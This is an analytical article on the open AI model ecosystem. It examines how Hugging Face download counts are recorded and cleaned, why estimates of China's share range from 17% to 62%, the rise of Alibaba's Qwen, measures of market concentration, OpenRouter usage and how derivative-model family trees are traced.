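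Outsiders take part least in the costly early stages of developing a model. Some companies treat their training methods as trade secrets, and few outsiders have the necessary computing power or skills. SpeakLeash's volunteers help collect data and judge answers for its Polish model, Bielik, but a small internal team does most of the training because few people in Poland know how. Timing is also an obstacle, because a new partner who arrives halfway through a training run may upset the whole plan, whereas a software project can accept a good idea at any point.

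Developers sometimes work with outsiders before releasing a model, mostly on data, tests and shared software, and mostly by invitation. Hugging Face gave some start-ups an unfinished version of SmolLM and used their feedback in the final stage of training. AI Singapore has worked with the teams behind Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which may give speakers of South-East Asian languages some influence over the next base model. Outsiders can also have influence without an invitation. Researchers who studied rare pieces of text that make models fail gave Ai2 ideas that improved its later models. In each case, the developer was free to ignore the advice.

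After release, participation widens quickly. The Chinese institute BAAI published a dataset for the later stages of training, and within three months other developers had used it on more than 130 models. The original developer may still keep some control through the licence. Llama's licence requires derivatives to keep the Llama name and very large users to obtain special permission. An engineer at Ant Group told the researchers that he could not get access through Llama's approval process because he was in mainland China.

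Aya and BLOOM show that a large community can help make a model from the start. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, and over 1,000 volunteers from more than 250 organisations worked on BLOOM, using a French public supercomputer. But the 14 cases overstate how common such projects are among widely used models. Linåker and colleagues began with the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria, noticed that community-driven projects were missing, and added some. The most downloaded models therefore seem to come mainly from organisations that make training decisions in private.

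## Counting model downloads

Rankings of open models are nearly always based on Hugging Face download counts. Analysts using these counts have put China's share at 17% and at 56%. Neither figure is a mistake; they differ because a download is an odd unit and each team cleaned the counts in its own way.

### What Hugging Face records

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts downloads by counting requests for a chosen "query file" in each model's repository. If it counted every file, one person fetching one model might register thirty downloads, because a repository can hold dozens of files and a large model's weights usually fill several of them. The query file is usually config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture. Anyone who requests config.json adds a download, even if they never fetch the weights.

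Hugging Face can count a download even when a program doesn't fetch config.json. It counts GET requests, which ask for a file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details such as the file's size and version. Programs often send a HEAD request to check that the copy on the user's disk is still current. A researcher who downloaded a model in January and has run the same script every morning since may have added a download a day to the count, despite fetching the weights only once.

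Hugging Face counts downloads differently for some kinds of model. GGUF is a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, and a GGUF repository often offers the same model at a dozen levels of compression. Hugging Face counts each file separately, so somebody who copies the whole repository registers a dozen downloads, though most people take only one file. Software libraries can also propose their own query files, and if a library's rule doesn't match a model's files, the model may show no downloads.

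Hugging Face publishes a model's download count for the past 30 days, which can rise or fall, and its all-time count, which should never fall. In June 2026, a user who had been recording the all-time counts every day reported that they had dropped for several models, in a thread on Hugging Face's forum titled *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Between 8 and 13 June, the count for Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million. The count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from another Chinese developer, fell by 10.4%. A staff member eventually replied that this was a known issue and the team was working on it, but gave no cause.

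Analysts often estimate new downloads by subtracting one day's all-time count from the next day's. In June that method produced negative downloads because the all-time count fell. One reply in the thread recommends leaving such days blank and recording the fall separately as a revision. That is better than entering a zero, which would hide the revision. The method can also overstate a day's downloads, because Hugging Face sometimes records delayed downloads on a single day, according to project documentation quoted in The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), a machine-written article.

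### Downloads without users and users without downloads

Much of the download traffic comes from software running unattended. When programmers change vLLM, automatic tests load a small model to check that it still works. One model used in these tests is OPT-125M, which Meta released in 2022 and which hardly anyone would now choose for real work. Longpre and colleagues cite its downloads as an example of automated traffic.

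New models attract this traffic too. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of who makes and uses open language models, suggests that developers may use the smallest model with an unusual design to represent all models of that design in their tests. Some people also download a model repeatedly to make it look popular, according to AI World, a website that charts AI data.

Download counts also miss some use. A company can download a model once, store it, and copy it from there to a thousand servers. Cloud providers do the same for their customers. People can also get models from other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Tests mostly inflate the counts of small models. Stored copies probably cause more undercounting for large models, because few people can run these at home. Leaving out ModelScope's downloads probably lowers China's measured share.

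Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trends hold despite these problems, because the other measures of use they examined correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads. That correlation is reasonable support for the rankings but weaker support for exact shares, since two strongly correlated measures can still give different figures for a leader's share.

### One download per user per day

Longpre and colleagues had Hugging Face's internal records, so they could remove much of the repetition directly. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. They then applied their minimum of 200 downloads and, for most results, their one-year age limit.

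Suppose three models have the following traffic in a 30-day month:

- A thousand people each fetch a new language model once, and one company's servers request it 50 times a day.
- Twenty test systems each request an old test model 100 times a day.
- A new hobby model gets 150 downloads from 150 people, its first and last.

| Model | Raw count | One per user per day | At least 200 in total | Less than a year old |
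| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New language model | 2,500 | 1,030 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| Old test model | 60,000 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Hobby model | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The test model's share of downloads falls from 96% in the raw count to 34% after the first step and zero at the end. The first step accounts for most of this drop, but it works only if Hugging Face can recognise a test system as the same user each time. That is probably harder when the tests run on rented machines with changing addresses.

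Even after the first step, the number of downloads doesn't equal the number of users. The company in the example still contributes 30 downloads and each individual one. AI World describes the cleaned data as counting one download per user, which would be a much stricter rule than one per user per day. Under the daily rule, people who use programs such as LM Studio, which need to fetch a model only once to keep running it, count for less than someone whose script contacts the hub every morning.

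The age limit is the most debatable step. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) cites research that put average engagement with an open model at about six weeks, so a one-year limit looks generous. But a company may run the same text-search model for five years because it works and replacing it would mean reprocessing every document. The limit treats that company's downloads the same as those from an abandoned test, so it is better suited to measuring which models people are adopting than which ones they depend on.

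Outsiders can't repeat the first step because the public download counts don't identify users. Longpre and colleagues also built a public dashboard, which has to use those less precise counts.

### Following 1,500 language models

Lambert and Brand limited their count to about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT by well-known developers, such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. They left out image generators and models that only classify or search text, reasoning that small specialised models can dominate download counts while having little effect on technological progress. They assigned each model to the United States, China or Europe according to where its developer has its headquarters. Their list is public, so anyone can check it.

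They then removed outliers, days when a model's download count was implausibly high compared with its usual level. Their rule uses the interquartile range, the width of the band that contains the middle half of the days. If that band runs from 8,000 to 12,000 downloads, the range is 4,000, and 2.5 times that is 10,000. The usual form of the rule adds this to the top of the band, so any day above 22,000 would be an outlier. The rule catches sudden spikes but misses a test system that requests a model 5,000 times every day, because steady traffic is part of the usual level. It may also remove a real surge of interest in the week after a launch.

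Lambert and Brand applied the filter only to the monthly figures that Hugging Face supplied for the leading developers, which run to 10 July 2025. From August 2025 they added unfiltered monthly increases from their own daily record of the public all-time counts. China's lead over the United States grew from 23 million downloads at the start of that August to 428 million by March 2026, so nearly all of it built up in the unfiltered period. The size of the lead is therefore less certain than its existence, though nobody has shown that spikes favoured Chinese models in those months. The report's other measures also show China ahead.

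The report's totals also don't match. The three regions add up to 2.04 billion downloads, but Lambert and Brand write that the tracked models account for over 3 billion. The larger number may date from before they removed the outliers.

### Four figures for China's share

| China's share | Source | Period | What counts as a download | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17.1% | Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | One per user per day | All kinds, created in that period |
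| 41% | Hugging Face, spring report | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |
| 44.2% | Public dashboard | 2025 | Every counted request | All kinds, in their first year |
| 56% | Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to February 2026 | Every counted request, with some spikes removed | About 1,500 language models |

The gap between the 17.1% and 41% figures for China seems to come from downloads that belong to no country. In Longpre and colleagues' table, unaffiliated users account for 33.8% of downloads and international or online organisations for 23.8%. The eight countries listed account for 41.7%. China's 17.1% is 41% of that total, and the United States' 15.8% is 38% of it.

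Hugging Face's figures are very close to these. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary of the spring report, gives 41% for China and 36.5% for the United States. The match is partly luck, since the two periods overlap by only about half a year. In the same report, Hugging Face attributes about half of all-time downloads to individuals and to organisations with no clear base. China and the United States could hardly have 77.5% between them unless Hugging Face left most of those downloads out or credited them to the country of the base model.

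The 17.1% is therefore a low estimate of how much people use models of Chinese origin. The intermediary lmstudio-community has the most downloads in that table, at 16.4%. It counts as an international organisation even when the model it has repackaged is Chinese.

Repeat downloads matter more for the 44.2% figure. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the same project, covering downloads in 2025 of models in their first year. France's 30.8 million downloads are 0.5% of the total, which implies a total of around 6 billion. Longpre and colleagues' cleaned data cover more than five years but contain only 2.2 billion downloads. They call the dashboard's results "slightly different" from the paper's, which is hard to reconcile with such different totals. According to AI World, removing repeat downloads also moves large models such as DeepSeek-R1 much higher in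 the rankings.

Lambert and Brand's 56% means that Chinese models received 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads. Their method has no category for unaffiliated users, because every model on the list belongs to a known developer, and it leaves out the image and text-search models that make up much of the hub's traffic. The long period lowers China's share because it includes the months when Mistral and then Meta led. In the year to the end of February 2026, Chinese models received 1.05 billion of 1.70 billion new downloads, or 62%. Over nearly the same year, the gap between Lambert and Brand's figure and Hugging Face's is therefore 21 percentage points instead of 15, and most of it probably comes from the choice of which models to count.

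The 62% figure is the better guide to whose language models developers download, but it applies only to well-known developers. The 17.1% figure is based on the cleanest count of downloads across the whole hub, but more than half of those downloads aren't attributed to any country.

### Three billion Qwen downloads

Alibaba claims that Qwen, its family of open models, was downloaded 3 billion times in six months. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen's total downloads rose from 325 million at the beginning of September 2025 to 942 million at the beginning of March 2026. That increase of 617 million is about a fifth of Alibaba's figure, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which six months Alibaba means.

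Counts were much higher later in 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's tally for September credits Qwen with 51% of the downloads of the language models it tracked, and Meta with 4.6%, or 40.8 million. Those figures imply a total of nearly 890 million downloads in 30 days, including about 450 million for Qwen. The tally credits each download to the developer of the original base model, and 38% of Qwen's came from copies on other people's accounts, which leaves about 280 million from Alibaba's own accounts.

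Six months at September's rate would give 2.7 billion downloads if other people's copies are counted and 1.7 billion if they aren't. Qwen was growing quickly, so the real totals for the six months to September were probably lower. To reach 3 billion, Alibaba would need to count generously, for example by adding Qwen models that don't generate text, or downloads from ModelScope. The claim is therefore possible for a recent period under broad counting rules, but far too high for the winter of 2025–26 under Lambert and Brand's rules. Many of the downloads are repeats under either set of rules, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many people use Qwen.

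### The skew across repositories

Hugging Face's collection of public models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a summary of the autumn report released on 30 November, gives a total of over 3 million models but no newer figures for how downloads are distributed.

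theCUBE Research, a firm of technology analysts, concludes from the summer figures that use is concentrated around "a relatively small number of models". That is true relative to 2.96 million. But 1.5% of 2.96 million is about 44,000 models, more than anyone could try out in a lifetime. The 99.2% mainly shows how little the other 2.9 million matter, and most of those are experiments, intermediate versions and copies that their uploaders never expected anyone to use.

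Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 models with the most downloads in the 30 days to 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the sample's downloads and the top hundred had 53.4%. These are raw counts, and cleaning them would probably lower the shares a good deal. In Longpre and colleagues' table for the year to August 2025, the top ten models have about 13% of downloads, although the period and the age limit also differ.

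Comparing the 85.6% with earlier figures can't show whether unused models are becoming a larger share of the hub. In Longpre and colleagues' data, about 55% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in August 2025, which left 851,000 models with 200 or more. The summer 2026 figures leave only about 426,000. A model's lifetime total shouldn't fall, and it is unlikely that people deleted half of the hub's more popular models within a year, so the two counts must follow different rules.

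The number of unused models is probably growing. About one in seven repositories created in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent, according to 凤凰网. That figure includes datasets and small applications as well as models. An agent can upload every version it tries, so the share of models with almost no downloads may keep rising even if what people use doesn't change.

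### 2,875 models, not 200

The best-known statistic about concentration on Hugging Face is wrong. In its spring report, Hugging Face says the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of all models, account for 49.6% of downloads. The Open Source Initiative repeated this as "nearly half", and it is now commonly cited as evidence that few models matter.

The 49.6% figure comes from Longpre and colleagues, who wanted a sample small enough to examine by hand. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks from June 2020 to August 2025 and combined the lists, so any model that was in the top 200 for even one week was included. The resulting 2,875 models had 49.6% of all downloads. They made up about 0.15% of the 1.88 million models on the hub, roughly fifteen times the proportion in the popular version.

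The mistake is easy to make, since "top 200" and "49.6%" appear close together in the paper. The spring report's four authors had all worked on the paper too. They could have calculated a new figure for 200 models, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if that also came to exactly 49.6%.

Encouragingly, the original number also shows that new models kept joining the small group at the top, a fact that is lost in the misquotation. The combined list would have had 200 entries if the same models had led every week, and 53,000 if the whole top 200 had changed every week. It had 2,875, so an average of about ten models a week entered the top 200 for the first time.

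The popular version may still be close to the truth for raw downloads, since 200 models may well receive about half of them in a given month. If the top 100 had 53.4% of the downloads in Friedman's sample, the top 200 had more, and the sample probably covers most of the hub's monthly traffic. The right source for that claim would be a count of raw monthly downloads, because the 49.6% figure measures something else.

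### Small models and large ones

Small models receive most downloads. Among models whose size is known, the summer report attributes 83% of all-time downloads to those with under 1 billion parameters and 1% to those with over 100 billion. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, an analysis of data from October 2025, found that small models had an even greater lead among the accounts with the most downloads. Lambert and Brand's figures are quite different because they cover only language models.

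| Models covered | Size in parameters | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models of known size, all time to summer 2026 | Under 1 billion | 83% |
| | Over 100 billion | 1% |
| The 50 most downloaded accounts, models of known size | Under 1 billion | 92% |
| | Under 200 million | 70% |
| About 1,500 language models, to February 2026 | Under 10 billion | About 75% |
| | 7 to 9 billion | 34% |

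Most models under 200 million parameters do narrow jobs such as sorting documents, matching a search query to a text or recognising objects in a picture. They run on cheap hardware, often inside other software without its users knowing. Even among language models, small ones get more downloads because people use them for tests and out of habit. Six of Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the tracked models of six rival developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia, combined.

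There are also many more small models than large ones. To allow for this, Hugging Face's spring report compares the leading models in each size class, using figures from Lambert and Brand's project. A typical top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets about four times as many downloads as one with over 100 billion, a much smaller gap than the raw totals suggest.

The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are still of small models, but a minority of users have moved to very large ones. Download counts give these users little weight, because a company that downloads a trillion-parameter model once and serves it to a million customers adds one download, while a test system that requests OPT-125M every hour adds 24 a day.

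## Following the leaders in downloads and use

Download counts are flawed, but they can show which developers are gaining or losing ground if the counting method stays the same. Since 2020, the lead among open models has passed from a few American companies to many hobbyists. Among language models, the lead has since passed from Mistral to Meta and then to Alibaba.

### From three companies to thousands of hobbyists

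According to Longpre and colleagues, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face before late 2022, and the hundred largest developers had over 90%. Most of these downloads were of small models that sort or search text, such as Google's BERT.

Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, attracted a different group of users. Image models of its type grew from under 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year. Hobbyists could teach the generator a new artistic style with a small adapter, and thousands of them published the results. Developers outside the top 20 went from 20% of downloads to over 50%, and the share from companies fell as the share from people with no declared affiliation rose.

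| Type of developer | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Volunteer communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Three-quarters of the companies' loss had happened by 2023, and unaffiliated users have gained no share since 2024. The fall from about 70% to 37% is in industry's share of downloads of the 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand, though Hugging Face describes it as a change in industry's share of "overall development". Downloads seem to be counted under whoever uploaded each model, so a compressed copy of a company's model on a hobbyist's account would count as the hobbyist's. A company can also lose share without losing users. Google's share would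 have fallen even if everyone who used BERT had kept using it, because so many new people came for image models.

The method may also exaggerate the fall. Longpre and colleagues count a download only in a model's first year, and Hugging Face did not record creation dates before 2022. If BERT counts as a 2022 model, its downloads drop out of the figures in 2023, even if people kept using it. But concentration also fell in their version without an age limit, so this can't explain the whole change.

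Longpre and colleagues put HHI in 2021 at about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. Their wording could also mean the reverse, but an HHI of 0.6 requires one holder to have a share of at least 72%, and no developer could have had that much while three companies together held 40 to 60%. They give later values of HHI and the Gini coefficient only in charts, which show concentration falling steeply, especially in early 2024, then starting to rise in 2025.

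The shares of the ten leading accounts give a rough estimate of HHI for models created and downloaded in the year to August 2025. The squares of those shares add up to 0.046, and the other accounts can add at most 0.010, because none has more than 2.2%. This puts HHI at about 0.05, equivalent to some 20 developers with equal shares, compared with about three in 2021.

So the rise in 2025 started from a low level. DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads that year and Qwen 4.6%, while the intermediary lmstudio-community had 16.4%. Even if all of lmstudio-community's downloads had been of DeepSeek models, HHI would have stayed below 0.09. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports raw counts from October 2025 in which the 50 leading accounts received 80% of all downloads, which suggests a similar structure. Friedman calculates a Gini coefficient of 0.78 for July 2026,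 but this figure covers only the 3,000 most downloaded models, so it can't extend the earlier series.

### Mistral, then Llama, then Qwen

The history of language models alone is quite different. Lambert and Brand's figures begin in November 2023. The French company Mistral led in the early months, thanks to Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta took the lead after it released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Qwen's all-time total passed Llama's in September 2025, at 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million, and was almost twice as large by March 2026. DeepSeek passed Mistral in January 2026.

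Monthly downloads are better than all-time totals for following changes of leader, because the totals are slow to reflect them. Suppose one developer has 300 million downloads and adds 10 million a month, while another has 200 million and adds 30 million. The second is already getting three times as many new downloads, but its total will take five months to catch up.

In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads and eight other leading developers had 71.2 million combined. In December 2025 the figures were 87.5 million and 61.3 million, so Qwen's share of the nine developers' downloads rose from 59% to 68% in two months. Lambert and Brand warn that the release of Qwen3.5 in February may exaggerate the lead.

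The comparison also seems to leave out Google. The eight rivals that Lambert and Brand name for December are Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google is bigger than some of these and probably bigger than Meta. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, cites Hugging Face counts of 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026 up to August. Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian news article *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, gives Hugging Face's figure for Qwen as 2.045 billion.

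Qwen had about five times as many downloads as Google and nine times as many as Meta. Its total is a third lower than the 3 billion downloads Alibaba claimed for the six months to August, even though Qwen's total covers a slightly longer period.

By September, Qwen had 51% of the language-model downloads in The Stochastic Parrot's tally, while Meta's share had fallen from 30% to 5%. Qwen's share alone puts the HHI at 0.26 or more (0.51²). Language models are now about as concentrated as the whole hub was in 2021, with one Chinese company in place of several American ones. This comparison is rough, because the tally credits copies to the developer of the base model.

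Qwen doesn't lead at every size. In Lambert and Brand's data, it has 44% of downloads of models with under 10 billion parameters, but DeepSeek has 47% of those with over 250 billion.

### Why turnover matters as well as level

Two markets with three developers each can be equally concentrated every year but differ in whether the leader changes. In the first, the same developer has 60% of downloads every year for three years and the others have 20% each. In the second, the shares are the same but each developer leads for one year. HHI is 0.44 every year in both. Users may be stuck in the first market, while in the second many have switched twice and no leader can count on keeping them. Adding the three years together would hide the second market's high yearly concentration, because each developer would have a third of the total and HHI would be 0.33.

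The history of language models suggests that users can leave a leading model family. Rai describes a cycle that should protect Qwen, in which developers adopt its models and build derivatives that attract more users. Alibaba also sells access to Qwen through its cloud service in South-East Asia and Africa. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an earlier analysis of the same kind of data, predicts that Qwen's advantage will take a year or more to disappear. But Llama benefited from a similar cycle in 2024, when more new derivatives came from it than from any other family, and Meta still lost its lead in downloads the following year.

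It is less clear that turnover has opened the market to new kinds of developer. Mistral, Meta and Alibaba could all pay for large training runs, and no volunteer project has led the ranking. Many existing users also stayed with Llama, which gained another 152 million downloads in the six months after Qwen overtook it. Some of those downloads were surely automatic, but they suggest that new projects choose whichever model is best at the time while older projects keep the one they have.

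### How long a model lasts

Hugging Face's figure of about six weeks for average engagement with an open model measures discussion on the model's page. It comes from *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* by Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), who collected comments and pull requests made between May 2022 and December 2024 and found that activity on a model lasted 43.49 days on average. Only 8.5% of the 1.12 million models had any such activity.

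People can keep using a model long after they stop discussing it. Choksi and colleagues noticed that many comments came from people who were having trouble getting a model to run. Someone who solves the problem has no reason to write again, even if they use the model for years.

The average is probably too low even as a measure of discussion. A model released in early November 2024 could have had at most five or six weeks of activity before the data ended, and many models were that recent. Developers released about 15 times as many models in the last three months of the study as in the first three. But a few models with very long discussions raise the average, so discussion of a typical model may end sooner.

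Choksi and colleagues found that users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, gather around each new release, ask questions for a few weeks and then move to the next one. Participation falls most steeply for the models with the most participants. In open-source software, by contrast, they note that a popular project usually keeps its contributors for longer because switching is hard.

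People can keep downloading a model for years after its release. The most downloaded model in Friedman's July 2026 sample was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing texts, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded in the year to August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report.

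Lambert and Brand have a better way to compare the staying power of language models. Their relative adoption metric compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

Relative adoption = the model's total downloads after t days / the tenth-highest total after t days in its size class

For example, one week after its release, Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads. The tenth-highest total for a model in its class at that age was about 24,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored about 7.

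| Model | Score after 7 days | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 19.2 | 20.3 after 180 days |
| DeepSeek OCR | 12.7 | 2.3 after 180 days |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.2 | 0.8 after 90 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 1.6 | 9.6 after 90 days |

These models don't share a six-week lifespan. OpenAI's kept its early advantage for half a year, and Moonshot's became much more popular after a slow start. Because the metric uses running totals, a falling score means that a model's total is growing more slowly than the benchmark, not necessarily that people have stopped downloading it. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the period that Lambert and Brand tracked, but by May 2026 it was the fourth most downloaded model in its class, so most of its downloads must have come later than usual.

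### The leaders on OpenRouter

Downloads don't show how much a model is used afterward. OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models, measures use more directly by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Its rankings of open models have different leaders from Hugging Face's, and the leaders change faster.

| Developer | Share of open models' tokens |
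| --- | --- |
| Meta | 37.4% in January 2025, none by August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Up to 75.6% in June 2025, 31.1% in January 2026 |
| Xiaomi | None before December 2025, 27.2% in January 2026 |

Xiaomi, better known for its phones, reached second place about a month after releasing a single large model, MiMo-V2-Flash. Programmers on OpenRouter can often switch models by editing one line of code, which helps explain Xiaomi's quick rise. Concentration fell as the leaders changed. DeepSeek's share alone put the HHI at 0.57 or higher in June 2025, while the two leaders' shares together contributed only 0.17 in January 2026.

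These results differ from Hugging Face's rankings partly because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures only for the ten most used open models each month. Meta's "none" therefore means no Llama model made the top ten. Qwen, which has dozens of models in different sizes, could have had substantial total use without any one of them making the list.

OpenRouter also misses most users of AI. Its counts leave out people who run a model on their own machine, companies that host one on their own servers, and customers who buy access directly from a developer or cloud provider. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because they found its range of models and its user base too limited, and thought that it favoured models unavailable through other services. OpenRouter mainly handles requests to chat and coding models, so its data include little use of the small text-search models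 that account for so many downloads.

OpenRouter's figures are still good evidence about programmers who can choose freely among many models, both open and closed. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. It was the first time an open model's developer had come first. Eight of the ten most used models that month, measured in tokens, had open weights. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its prices for model output by between 2.3 and 4.6 times. It is unclear whether DeepSeek will keep its lead, since other companies can host the same weights and charge less.

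### What developers and researchers say they use

Surveys can include people whom OpenRouter and Hugging Face miss. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These three groups add up to 100%, so the percentages leave out developers who use no AI models.

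The survey counts people, so a developer who runs a small open model once a week counts as much as one who sends a closed model thousands of requests a day. Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to take open models into production, meaning into a product or system in real use.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, attributes this gap to poor tools for deploying open models rather than to the models' capability. Its survey results only partly support this. Respondents most often named the cost of infrastructure and computing as a difficulty (27%), followed by security, privacy and compliance (26%). Complexity of deployment came fourth (23%), and 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Better tools might reduce some of the costs, but companies would still have to pay for the hardware.

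*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined which AI models researchers used in 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. A language model listed the AI models used in each paper, and a manual check of 100 papers found the lists 94.6% accurate. Open-weight language models appeared in 22,883 papers.

| Developer | Papers using its open models | Share of all papers using open models |
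| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 15,126 | 66% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 8,788 | 38% |
| Mistral | 5,359 | 23% |
| Google | 4,372 | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 3,815 | 17% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a typical paper uses several models. Meta can lead here while Qwen leads in recent downloads because the totals include the years when Llama was the usual choice, and papers often appear months after the experiments. Researchers may also keep using an old model to compare their results with earlier work.

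Since the beginning of 2023, 53.6% of papers have used an open-weight language model and 47.8% have used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Researchers have a particular reason to choose open models, because some experiments are impossible without the weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) found more than 250 publications with such experiments. Research papers are therefore a poor guide to what businesses use.

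Closed models are more concentrated in this record than open ones. OpenAI's models appear in 95% of the papers that use a closed model from the three companies. By June 2026, a third of those papers depended on at least one version that its provider had shut down, and for 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had been shut down. Llama is losing popularity, but a researcher who kept a copy can still repeat an old experiment with it.

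### Closed models' share of use and revenue

In November 2025, Nagle and Yue estimated that closed models had about 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite this estimate.

The second figure follows almost entirely from the first and the difference in price. Longpre and colleagues also mention that open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. If 80 units of closed use cost 6 each and 20 units of open use cost 1 each, closed models account for 480 of the 500 spent, or 96%. The revenue figure therefore adds little evidence that customers find closed models more valuable, beyond the fact that they pay the higher price for most of their use. It also leaves out the value of open models to people who run them on their own computers and pay the developers nothing.

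No later estimate of both shares seems to have appeared, and the market has changed a lot since 2025. Eight of OpenRouter's top ten models are open, which suggests that open models' share of use has grown, at least among programmers who compare models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. They think recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because they can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's revenue past $65 billion a year.

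Even if open models gained much more use, their share of revenue would remain well below their share of use. If their share of use doubled from 20% to 40% and closed models still cost six times as much for the same use, customers would spend nine times as much on closed models as on open ones. Open models would then have 10% of the revenue.

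## Tracing which models others build on

Analysts trace derivative models back to their base models to find dependence that download counts can miss. For example, if a developer fine-tunes Qwen to read contracts, downloads of the new model count towards the developer's account, but its users depend on choices that Alibaba made in training Qwen. Those users may not know which model the developer started from.

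### How to build a family tree, and what goes wrong

When an uploader names a base model on a model card, the new model's public record gets a tag with the base model's name and often the type of relationship, as in `base_model:finetune:`. Laufer and colleagues built their trees by collecting these tags for all 1.86 million models in their snapshot. They downloaded the records in batches of up to 1,000, then fetched 1.25 million model cards one at a time.

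The most common problem is a missing tag, which makes a derivative look like an original. Laufer and colleagues found that models in family trees nearly always have a card, but this is almost true by definition, because the tag that places a model in a tree comes from its card. Longpre and colleagues found that Hugging Face's records often left out a model's origins, so they had trained annotators trace them for the 2,875 leading models in their sample. Nobody could do that by hand for millions of models, but comparing the weights is a possible alternative, since a fine-tune's parameters usually stay close to its parent's. Laufer and colleagues cite research suggesting that the weights can also help show which of two related models came first.

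Format conversions cause the opposite problem, because they add models to the tree without adding anything new. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face's summer report counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format, of which Qwen's own account had published 54. The number of repositories declaring GGUF grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 16% for those declaring Transformers. A count that includes conversions will therefore increasingly measure how many people repackage models.

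Spam can also distort the count. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has had more than five downloads and its base model is on their list of language models. They leave out GGUF files and similar conversions. Even so, they attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through the filter.

### Wide and shallow families

Laufer and colleagues counted how often certain small patterns, such as a parent with two children, occur among fine-tunes. They did this to compare related models, but the counts also show how concentrated fine-tuning was in 2025.

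They found 191,072 pairs of a parent and its fine-tune, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning two fine-tunes of the same parent. The chance that two fine-tunes picked at random have the same parent is therefore:

119,795,843 / (191,072 × 191,071 / 2) ≈ 0.0066

This is nearly the HHI for parents, and it corresponds to about 150 equally popular parents. The study also counted 193 billion groups of three siblings. A parent with 10,600 fine-tunes would produce more groups than that by itself, so the most popular parent had fewer than 10,600 fine-tunes. It must also have had at least 4,800, because if every family were smaller than that, there would be fewer groups of three for each pair of siblings than the study found. Its share of all fine-tunes was therefore between 2.5% and 5.5%.

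Most families had few generations. Only 21% of the fine-tunes had a parent that was itself a fine-tune, and 6% had three generations of recorded ancestors. The ten largest families, which also include other types of derivative, grew slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off.

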